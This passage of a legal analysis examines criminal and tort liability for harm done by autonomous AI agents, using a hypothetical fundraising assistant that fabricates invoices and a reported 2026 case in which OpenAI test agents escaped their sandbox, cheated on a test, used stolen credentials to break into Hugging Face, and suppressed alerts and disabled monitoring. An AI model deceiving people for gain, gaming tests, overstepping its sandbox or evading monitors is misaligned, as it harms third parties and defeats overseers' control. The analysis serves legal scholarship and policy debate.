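A company has no mind, so courts have to decide whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. Courts in the United States use *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), which makes a company guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court approved this rule in 1909, in a case about a railway that paid illegal rebates to favoured customers.

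English law is narrower. Courts used to consider only the few people who were the company's "controlling mind and will", such as directors. They now ask whether the person who acted was a senior manager acting within their authority (Slabe, 2026, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*).

Both rules require a human offender. If a clerk at the fundraising company invented the invoices to increase the company's income, an American court could convict the company of fraud. If the assistant invents them, no employee has committed a crime that could count as the company's. So a company that replaces clerks with software may reduce its risk of a conviction, even if the software produces false invoices as often as the clerks did.

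Under a 2007 statute, an English court can convict a company of manslaughter if gross failures in how its senior managers ran it caused a death, even if no individual is guilty. Krook favours a broader Australian idea called "systems intentionality", in which a company's policies and practices show its state of mind. Under this idea, a company with poor testing and a poor safety culture could be reckless as a whole. The High Court of Australia reasoned this way in *Productivity Partners* (2024), but that was a consumer-protection case. Krook accepts that applying the idea to AI would require changes to civil and criminal law.

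### Treating the AI's conduct as the company's

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would close the gap by changing *respondeat superior*. According to Slabe, Diamantis argues that the assumption that a company can act only through people is out of date. If a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct should count as the company's own, as an employee's does. Courts would infer the guilty mind from patterns of harmful conduct.

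The proposal would fill the gap in the argument about hacking by treating the agents' intentional access to Hugging Face as OpenAI's. It would also remove the advantage a company gains by replacing a dishonest clerk with dishonest software.

Slabe raises three objections. First, the company's safeguards would make no difference to its guilt, so a court would treat versions B and C alike. Second, a pattern of harmful conduct may be hard to prove, as the size and cost of METR's investigation suggest. Third, the prosecutor would still have to fit the AI's behaviour to an existing crime.

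The benefit requirement is another difficulty. The fundraising company presumably earns fees from the assistant's work, so it benefits from the false invoices. It is much less clear that OpenAI benefited from the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on a test meant to give OpenAI accurate information about them, and they later broke into OpenAI's own systems.

Mukherjee and Chang's framework, Operational Agency, is more cautious. It would use an AI system's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it, without giving the system legal personality. A court would examine how the system pursues goals as a stand-in for intent, how it predicts the results of its actions as a stand-in for foresight, and its safeguards as a stand-in for care. The court would then map how the people, companies and systems affected one another, and divide responsibility among them.

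In the fundraising case, the assistant pursued payments and presumably predicted that official-looking invoices would produce them. Neither fact shows what the developers intended or foresaw. The safeguards are better evidence, because people chose them. If nothing in the system checked invoices against the list of pledges, that shows the company was careless.

The framework is therefore better suited to negligence than to fraud. Its five case studies come from tort, civil rights, constitutional law and antitrust. In a fraud trial, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant was dishonest, and evidence that the assistant behaved like a dishonest person would not be enough.

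### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe proposes a new crime that does not require a guilty human or a guilty machine. The prosecutor would have to prove two things:

1. An AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute.
2. The defendant developed and deployed the system, whether by releasing it or by using it internally.

The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions, and exercised due diligence, to prevent such harm.

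Slabe's proposed offence is modelled on section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. According to Slabe, a large organisation is guilty under that section if a person associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Section 199 does not cover the fundraising assistant, because an AI system is not a person and cannot commit the underlying fraud. Slabe's offence avoids this problem because it does not require an underlying crime.

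Slabe cites two Supreme Court cases as American precedents, *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975). The court upheld the convictions of senior officers for what their employees had done. The prosecutor did not have to show that the officers had taken part or known about it, but an officer who was powerless to prevent the violation had a defence.

A similar rule for AI would discourage executives from avoiding bad news, since ignorance would not protect them. But both cases arose under food and drug law, and Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. The rule could also punish executives for their job titles if courts interpreted "powerless" too narrowly. Slabe would prosecute the company, and uses the cases only to show that a court can find the guilty act in one party's conduct and look for fault in another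 party.

The strongest objection to Slabe's offence is that it reverses the usual burden of proof. Slabe describes it as essentially a negligence offence in which the defendant has to prove that it was careful. In most criminal trials, the prosecutor has to prove fault and the defendant gets the benefit of the doubt. Slabe argues that the reversal is justified because the company has the evidence. That is a good argument for a company like OpenAI, which controlled what outside investigators could see, but a small developer with poor records could be convicted despite having been careful.

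It is also unclear what counts as a reasonable precaution when the technology changes every few months. If courts use the industry's normal practice as the standard, they will be judging companies by a standard those companies set. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes the offence would mainly change how companies behave. The offence would also allow a court to withdraw a model or supervise a company's reforms, which damages do not allow.

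Slabe rejects strict criminal liability for serious harm, partly because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express.

### The four versions in court

In version A, a prosecutor could not prove intention, knowledge or recklessness, and would have no guilty employee through whom to convict the company. Under Slabe's offence, the company could face trial if the donors' losses exceeded the threshold, which Slabe does not specify. It would probably be acquitted, since few people would expect precautions against a danger nobody knew about.

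The result in version B is similar. The company took all reasonable care, so it was not reckless, and it should have a defence under Slabe's offence. But it would have to prove that defence, which is why Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision about safeguards before making it. Only Diamantis's proposal would put this company in serious danger of conviction, which seems a good reason to prefer Slabe's.

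Version C is the hardest case under current law. If the assistant invented invoices in most of the company's tests, a jury might infer that the manager who approved the release intended it to happen again. If it did so only once in 10,000 tests, the manager took a risk, which is not the same as intending to defraud anyone.

The English Fraud Act 2006 helps the prosecutor a little, because a person who makes a false statement need only know that it might be untrue. But that person must also be dishonest and intend a gain or loss, and the manager did not personally make the statements in the invoices. Even if a court convicted the manager, an English court could convict the company under the ordinary rule only if the manager was senior enough. An American court could convict the company whatever the manager's rank, provided the manager acted partly for the company's benefit.

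Slabe's offence would make version C much simpler to prosecute, because the prosecutor would not need to show what any manager was thinking. The company would have to explain why releasing a system with a known fault was reasonable.

In version D, criminal liability under current law is most likely once someone reads an alarm. Until then, the staff may have been merely careless, but anyone who has read an alarm knows that donors are receiving false invoices, and a prosecutor can argue that they dishonestly let the fraud continue. If nobody read the alarms, that argument fails, but the company would still struggle to prove due diligence under Slabe's offence.

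Slabe's definition of deployment would also cover OpenAI's internal test. OpenAI could say that it had closed the known route out of its network before restarting the test. A prosecutor would ask why OpenAI was not using its monitors. The case might never reach these arguments, because the damage to Hugging Face was fairly small and a high statutory threshold could exclude it.

### Has anyone brought charges?

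By early December 2026, no prosecutor had announced criminal charges over the attack on Hugging Face. State attorneys general wrote in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the FBI. According to Slabe, Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing it.

The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August. Slabe says it was issued under consumer-protection law. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware's Department of Justice has also served an investigative subpoena. California has filed a civil lawsuit seeking an injunction, restitution and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026). *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging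 Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless", but he was opening a Senate inquiry, not making a criminal charge.

In April, before the attack, Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a separate matter, a deadly shooting at Florida State University, according to Burg (2026) in *OpenAI Under Criminal Investigation*. A person did the killing in that case, so a prosecutor would be asking whether OpenAI had helped a human offender.

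In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed new criminal penalties for AI companies. *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026) describes them as penalties for corporations whose chatbots "engage in crimes", but *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (WFSU News, 2026) refers to products that "aid or abet crimes". The wording matters because a law about aiding crimes might require a human criminal, while a law about engaging in them could cover an AI that acts alone.

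The proposal suggests that Uthmeier does not think existing law goes far enough. The lack of charges against OpenAI is weaker evidence about the law, since federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges.

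## Is "the AI acted on its own" a defence in a civil suit?

A civil claim is easier to win than a prosecution. The donors who paid the false invoices would only have to show that their account is probably true, and they would not have to prove that anyone at the company was dishonest. The company would naturally reply that nobody told the assistant to send the invoices.

Air Canada tried a defence of this kind and lost. In 2022 its chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-price flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on this defence, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02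 in damages and fees.

That was an easy case, because the chatbot had only given wrong information on the airline's own website. A defendant has a stronger argument when an agent forms a plan nobody suggested and carries it out against strangers.

### The parts of a negligence claim

Foreseeability matters to duty, breach and causation in a negligence claim. According to *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a breach is conduct that creates an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm, and causation also depends on the harm being foreseeable.

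Duty is usually easy to establish when a defendant has injured somebody or damaged their property. It is harder for the donors, because they lost only money, and courts are wary of negligence claims for purely financial loss. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of people out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. The donors have a stronger case than those businesses, since the assistant wrote to them directly and they relied on what it wrote. They could also ask the hospital to return payments they had made by mistake, without proving that anyone was careless.

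For breach, the best-known American test comes from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that checking every invoice against the list of pledges would cost the company $20,000. If the company should have seen a 5% chance of a $1 million fraud, the expected loss is $50,000, and leaving out the check was careless. If the chance was 1%, the expected loss is only $10,000 and the company was entitled to save its money. Nobody can measure *P* very well for a new kind of agent, so the two sides would probably argue about it for days.

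The donors must then show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. Hugging Face would have unusually good evidence of this if it sued, because OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. Most victims would have much less evidence. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on agents and tort law, compares an agent with a model that drafts an email. The user prompts the model for the email and decides whether to send it. An agent that remembers earlier sessions and sends messages by itself produces a "long, branching, partially opaque causal chain". The donors would need the assistant's logs, which the company has, to follow that chain.

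### When a later act lets the first wrongdoer off

A careless defendant can escape liability if a later act was so independent and unexpected that the law treats it as the real cause of the harm. American lawyers call this a superseding cause. If a builder leaves a ladder against a house, a court might hold the builder liable when a burglar uses it to break in, but would be very unlikely to do so when a sniper climbs it to shoot someone.

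The claim that the system itself chose the harm fits most naturally under this rule. If the assistant's turn to fraud was a superseding cause, the company would owe the donors nothing, even if it had trained the assistant carelessly.

However, the rule fits an AI agent's act badly, because it normally moves responsibility from one person to another, whom the victim can sue instead. An AI system has no bank account or insurance from which to pay damages. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) considers it a legal fallacy to treat AI systems as independent agents with no principal behind them, and argues that existing tort rules are flexible enough to deal with the harm AI systems cause.

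The defence could still apply when there is no one else to sue, because a natural event can also be a superseding cause if it is extraordinary enough. A developer could therefore compare its system to freak weather instead of a criminal. But the company trained the assistant and gave it the power to send invoices, while a defendant has no part in causing the weather.

The bigger obstacle is that a defendant who carelessly fails to guard against a likely act is not excused when that act happens. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), three officers took a group of young offenders to an island off the English coast and, according to the yacht's owners, went to bed instead of watching them. Some of the boys escaped, boarded one yacht and damaged another. The boys acted deliberately and of their own accord, but the House of Lords held that the government could still be liable to the owners.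 The officers were there to stop the boys escaping, so the escape could hardly excuse their failure to do so.

OpenAI is in much the same position as those officers. It kept its agents in a sandbox because it was asking them to hack, and without the sandbox they might hack the wrong computers.

### The kind of harm and its exact course

A developer's defence therefore depends mainly on whether the harm was foreseeable, and that depends on how the court describes the harm. Two classic English-language cases from the 1960s show how much the description matters.

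In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while two boys were playing there, and an explosion burned one of them badly. The House of Lords allowed the boy's claim because anyone could have expected a lamp to burn a child, even though nobody could have expected an explosion. Soon afterwards, in *Doughty v Turner*, a cover slipped into a vat of extremely hot liquid, and a chemical reaction that nobody then knew about threw the liquid over a worker. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and rejected the worker's claim. It is hard to find a principle that explains both results.

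The donors and the company would have the same sort of dispute. The company would say that nobody foresaw an assistant billing people for pledges they never made. The donors would answer that by mid-2025 researchers had warned about AI systems using dishonest means in general. They might even describe the harm as "an AI system does some kind of damage", which everybody foresaw.

"Some kind of damage" is too broad, because it would make every harm foreseeable and turn negligence into liability without fault. The company's description is too narrow, since any accident is unforeseeable if described in enough detail. The middle description, the use of dishonest means, works best because a developer can test for it. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the Journal of Tort Law, similarly argues that when an AI agent injures someone, calling the harm unforeseeable because it came about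 in a novel, complex or obscure way misplaces responsibility.

On the middle description, OpenAI would struggle to call the Hugging Face attack unforeseeable, because agents had already left their test environment and used strangers' credentials in May. The exact course was new, since OpenAI's agents got out in July through a previously unknown flaw.

A jury may be harsher than this. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. That is partly hindsight, and a careful company in version B would have good reason to worry about it. Monroy advises companies to document their risk controls.

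### California's ban on the defence

California has banned the defence by statute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 316 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, described it as "operatively a single sentence" in *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter urging Newsom to sign.

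The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". In the fundraising case, it would cover the company as developer and deployer, and the hospital as user. The ban applies to all civil actions, and the bill's definition of AI is broad enough to include search engines and social media algorithms as well as the most advanced models.

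The version that the two committees analysed in May and June 2025 contained only the definition and the ban. Supporters argued that victims should not have to wait for the courts to settle the question. The Children's Advocacy Institute compared the bill to the law on dog bites, and pointed out that courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability law as a corner store.

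Technology companies' trade groups opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress complained that it listed what defendants could not argue before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue. TechNet feared that it would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so create something close to strict liability. Both groups also predicted that it would discourage investment. By June, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the bill's purpose but worried that a judge might exclude any evidence about how the AI system had behaved.

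The Assembly committee answered that the bill did not change the basis for liability, and "simply eliminates a theoretical defense" that nobody seemed to have used in California and that would probably fail anyway. The California Senate Judiciary Committee added that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, conceded that it would not make those claims any easier to prove.

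Opponents nevertheless got what they wanted, an extra subsection in the final text that still lets a defendant present any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence that other people were at fault. The Children's Advocacy Institute told Newsom that Senate amendments had removed the opposition, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

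### What a developer may still argue

The added subsection made the bill much weaker than some legislators had expected. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted an analysis by the Assembly's Judiciary Committee, which predicted that defendants would argue that their AI had acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". Defendants can still make that argument under the final text.

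A developer in California can no longer avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted by itself, but it can still argue that it was not careless because no reasonable developer would have expected an AI to do this. Under the statute, premise 2 of the argument for the developers (the system itself chose the harm) is no longer a defence on its own. Premise 3 can still support a defence, but only as a claim about what was foreseeable.

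The company can use the assistant's logs to show that the assistant acted alone, but those logs don't show how careful the company was. To show that the fraud was unforeseeable, the company has to discuss its own tests, its staff's warnings and the published research. The Children's Advocacy Institute expects fewer motions and appeals, and earlier settlements, because rich defendants can no longer spend years litigating the autonomy question.

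The rule on superseding causes is less clear. In California a superseding cause is an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to prove, and the statute preserves "any other affirmative defense". A developer could therefore argue that it may still present the assistant's fraud as a superseding cause. The donors would reply that this is the banned defence under another name. Their reading seems better, because otherwise the ban would achieve almost nothing. A developer who blames a human saboteur has a much stronger defence, because then the AI did not cause the harm autonomously.

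Few other places have gone even this far. Utah adopted a narrower rule in 2024. A company accused of breaking the state's consumer-protection laws cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement or committed the act. In 2022, the European Commission proposed to make causation easier for victims to prove by letting courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

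### LASST's suit against OpenAI

Three suits in San Francisco Superior Court bear on these questions, although none is an ordinary negligence claim by a victim. The court does not appear to have ruled in any of them by early December 2026.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 of California's Penal Code, which forbids anyone to "knowingly and without permission" access someone else's computer or cause it to be accessed, and that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It wants injunctions and legal fees but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

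LASST relies on section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. That may work, but section 502 requires knowledge, and LASST has to prove it whether or not OpenAI offers a defence. If OpenAI says that none of its staff knew the agents were breaking into Hugging Face, it is denying part of LASST's case rather than arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Assembly committee raised the general problem in 2025 when it asked how civil claims that require intent would apply to harm caused by an AI system, but the bill left that unresolved.

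LASST could supply the missing knowledge in two ways. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST as alleging that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

The agents' records support the first allegation quite well, since some of the agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. But LASST would have to persuade the court to treat the agents' knowledge as OpenAI's. An employee's knowledge often counts as the employer's, but an AI agent is not an employee. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary of agency law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them rather than as agents in the legal sense. On that view, a program has no knowledge to attribute to its user. A court might decide that software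 that reasons about whether it has permission is no longer much like a tool, but that would be a new step.

LASST's second allegation depends on what people at OpenAI knew. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law" by failing to rein in agents that it knew were running amok. Staff had certainly seen signs of this in May and June. A court would have to decide whether section 502 requires knowing that agents have got out of a test or knowing that they will enter a particular company's servers. LASST's strongest evidence would be proof that someone at OpenAI noticed in May that agents were using strangers' Hugging Face tokens and let the tests go on.

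The word "knowingly" would also limit what LASST gains by winning. One of the injunctions it wants would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, including through AI agents. Another escape that OpenAI didn't expect might not break that order. LASST also makes a broader request for an order against unfair business practices that threaten serious harm to the public, which could do more to change how OpenAI runs its tests.

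### Who can sue when the victim does not

Hugging Face, which LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called "the obvious potential plaintiff", has not sued. Whitmer told WIRED there were "structural reasons" for this. Only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue under Section 502, so LASST cannot use it directly.

LASST therefore sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack.

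That is a weaker injury than a hacked server, but it may be enough to sue. In 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to an Aetna policy that threatened its mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. OpenAI will presumably argue that briefings about dangerous technology are part of LASST's normal work, and that a nonprofit should not be able to create its own injury by taking an interest in an injury to someone else.

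LASST's basis for suing creates another difficulty with section 1714.46. The ban concerns "the harm to the plaintiff", and the harm to LASST, the plaintiff, is lost staff time. OpenAI could argue that the ban does not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which harmed somebody else. LASST would answer that the break-in caused it to lose that time.

### The suit against five companies

Four other nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November, with LASST among their lawyers. Like LASST's own suit, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* asks for court orders rather than damages. It lists incidents beyond Hugging Face. In one, an agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. In another, an agent got round a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

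To show that harm was foreseeable, the nonprofits rely mainly on what the companies' leaders have told the public. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the risk of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also cite Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that has said such things in public can hardly argue that harm in general was unforeseeable.

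But these warnings are so broad that they would make almost any harm foreseeable, and they do not identify a precaution that a company failed to take. The nonprofits allege that no reliable method of controlling these systems exists, which implies that the only careful course is to stop building them. They write that the companies "must be stopped", which is a much larger demand than asking OpenAI to switch on its monitors. California judges can decline to hear an unfair-competition case that would require them to set complex economic policy, and the companies will surely ask them to.

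### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites the BBC as saying that this appears to be the first suit by a US state over the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta does not need to show that California lost money, because the Unfair Competition Law lets public prosecutors sue without an injury of their own. He can also ask for civil penalties, which LASST cannot.

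The state makes two kinds of claim, and the agents' independence is a poor defence against either. In one, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safety measures. He says the company assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. OpenAI's staff, not its agents, made those assurances, so if they were false, it does not matter to this claim who or what decided to attack Hugging Face.

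The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably harms a whole community, such as polluting a river. The state argues that the way OpenAI tests its models puts any computer connected to the internet at risk, and that other people should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable for public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The case required proof that the companies knew about the hazard, but not that they knew which children it would poison. Nuisance therefore fits OpenAI's conduct better than section 502 does, since the state can rely on what OpenAI knew about its agents in general.

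OpenAI has defences to the nuisance claim. The attack entered the systems of only a handful of companies, which hardly make up a community. OpenAI has also since shut down the models and strengthened its safeguards, so a judge may doubt that there is still a nuisance to stop. The state points in reply to the long list of other incidents, including more than 80 alleged losses of control. Boone reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

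Part of the dispute is about evidence. The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand documents through the court, and the public may learn who knew what before the tests resumed on 7 July.

### Other suits and investigations

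Several other governments are suing OpenAI, often over different harms. Florida sued in June, before the attack, and its Attorney General wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers and social media.

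Alabama and Delaware have served the subpoenas described earlier. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers.

Federal law on rogue agents remains unsettled. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt whether existing American law covers agents that act on their own. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil thinks the law needs three changes. Congress is drafting bills, and Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators of both parties to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable.

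### The four versions in a negligence suit

In version A the donors would probably lose, even in California. The company could not use as a defence that the assistant acted on its own, but it could argue that the fraud was unforeseeable. The donors' best hope is to describe the harm more broadly and find research showing that other systems had deceived people for gain.

The company in version B cannot claim that this kind of fraud was unforeseeable. It wins because it took all reasonable care and so did not breach its duty. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks, as the donors in version B would, whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to other people.

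Version C is close to a textbook case of negligence. The company's tests made both the kind of harm and exactly how it would happen foreseeable, and the company could have taken the precaution of fixing the assistant or delaying its release. The assistant's decision could not be a superseding cause, because the tests had made that decision foreseeable. The defence would fail even without section 1714.46. The company could still try to reduce its share of liability by blaming the hospital, for instance if the fundraising office had left donors' letters of complaint unread.

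The company would probably lose in version D as well, but the date of the alarm affects how much it owes. If its only carelessness was ignoring the alarm, it owes the donors only what they paid after its staff should have stopped the assistant. In both C and D the donors could also ask for punitive damages, which in California require clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud. Conscious disregard of other people's safety or rights can count as malice, but an officer, director or managing agent of the company must have been involved in it or approved it. An engineer silencing the alarm without such approval would not be enough.

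## Should developers who took reasonable care still pay?

The donors in versions A and B of the fundraising case lost their money, but a negligence claim would probably fail, because either nobody could have expected the fraud or the company was careful. Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove carelessness, so a blameless company could still have to pay.

Strict liability is old, but it applies only in a few kinds of case. The closest to AI are those involving dangerous activities, animals, employees and defective products. Nobody designed these rules for AI agents, and under most of them the donors would recover nothing.

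### Dangerous activities

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for injuries from flying rubble even if they took every precaution. They chose to profit from work that endangers their neighbours even when done carefully, and the neighbours can do little to protect themselves.

American lawyers call this an abnormally dangerous activity. Courts usually take the test from the Restatements, which are summaries of American law by the American Law Institute. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* lists six factors, which a court weighs together:

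- a high degree of risk to people, land or belongings
- the likelihood that any harm will be great
- the inability to eliminate the risk with reasonable care
- how uncommon the activity is
- how unsuitable it is for the place
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The newer *Restatement (Third)*, reprinted in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, has only two conditions. The activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

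Judges disagree about how to apply the factors. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Sykes, 2007) discusses a 1990 case about a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The trial judge held the company that shipped it strictly liable, but the appeal court reversed the decision because careful handling would have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it. In *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co.*, Pearson agreed that a gas company was not strictly liable for an explosion and wrote that great danger does not by itself justify strict liability.

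By the appeal court's reasoning, the attack on Hugging Face looks like the leaking tank car, because OpenAI was not using its monitors in those tests and ordinary care might well have prevented it. Version B is more like dynamite, because the company was careful and the harm happened anyway.

But the donors lost only money, and the *Restatement (Third)* rule covers only physical harm, meaning bodily injury or property damage. If the assistant also threatened an elderly donor with bailiffs and he had a heart attack, he would have suffered physical harm. In version A he would still lose, because the risk must be foreseeable. In version B he would have to show that running a fundraising assistant creates a highly significant risk of injury, which seems hopeless. He would do better to argue that the dangerous activity was creating the AI.

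### Weil's case for treating advanced AI like dynamite

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, makes that argument about frontier AI, the most capable systems. Weil objects that courts applying negligence law look only at how carefully someone carried out an activity. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people.

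A court hearing a case about AI would ask whether the developer had run the usual tests, but probably not whether anyone should have released a system whose abilities and goals nobody understands well. So a developer that followed standard practice would usually avoid paying damages, even if its engineers knew that standard practice was not good enough.

Strict liability would make developers pay even if they took reasonable care. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that it would be easier for courts to apply, since a jury would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. It would also give developers a reason to look for new safety measures instead of stopping at the established ones.

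One objection is that AI is too varied and too useful to class with dynamite. The term covers spam filters and chess programs as well as agents that can break into computers. More than a billion people use AI, so it is hard to call uncommon, and the older Restatement also counts an activity's value to the community in its favour.

Weil can answer that few companies train frontier models, even if many people use them. The law on explosives supports this answer. In *Yukon Equipment* (1978), the Alaska Supreme Court quoted an earlier Restatement, which said that explosives are not in common use because comparatively few people handle them, even though much construction depends on them.

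Shavell (2024), an economist at Harvard Law School, would drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon for strict liability to apply. Shavell considers this requirement a serious policy mistake because it exempts every dangerous activity that is widespread.

The explosives comparison fits a laboratory testing a new model's hacking ability well. It fits less well once thousands of businesses run agents for office work, because a court could then describe this as ordinary software use. Weil's proposal would be easier to apply if a statute defined which models were covered.

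A developer might also argue that the system's own decision should break the link between the dangerous activity and the harm. According to vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016), strict liability still applies when an animal, a force of nature or a careless third party sets off the harm. The Restatement does not settle whether it applies when a third person causes the harm deliberately. In *Yukon Equipment*, thieves blew up stored explosives to hide their theft, and the court still imposed liability on the companies responsible for the storage. So even if a court treated an AI agent like an independent criminal, the developer might still have to pay.

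### Tigers and dogs

A person who keeps a tiger is strictly liable for any physical harm it does. The *Restatement (Third)* defines a wild animal as one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone "unless restrained". Dog owners are strictly liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that their dog is abnormally dangerous for its kind. Otherwise, as Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability* explains, the victim must prove negligence. Dogs are common, useful and mostly harmless, whereas a tiger exposes the neighbours to a danger that they do not impose in return. Some states, including California, make owners pay even for a dog's first bite.

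OpenAI confined the agents it was testing because they might do harm if they got out, so they resemble the tiger. But they do not quite fit the definition, because they were likely to damage computers, not people. The fundraising assistant is more like a dog. In version A it had never harmed anyone before and there was no reason to expect that it would, so the man with the heart attack would have to prove negligence.

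In Version B, the company knew that AI systems in general sometimes turn to dishonest means, but liability under the rule depends on whether this animal is more dangerous than others of its kind. If every language model has the same tendency, the tendency is normal and, oddly, the company is not liable. A court could avoid that result only by treating all language models as wild animals, which would be hard to justify for a program that writes letters to donors.

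### Employees

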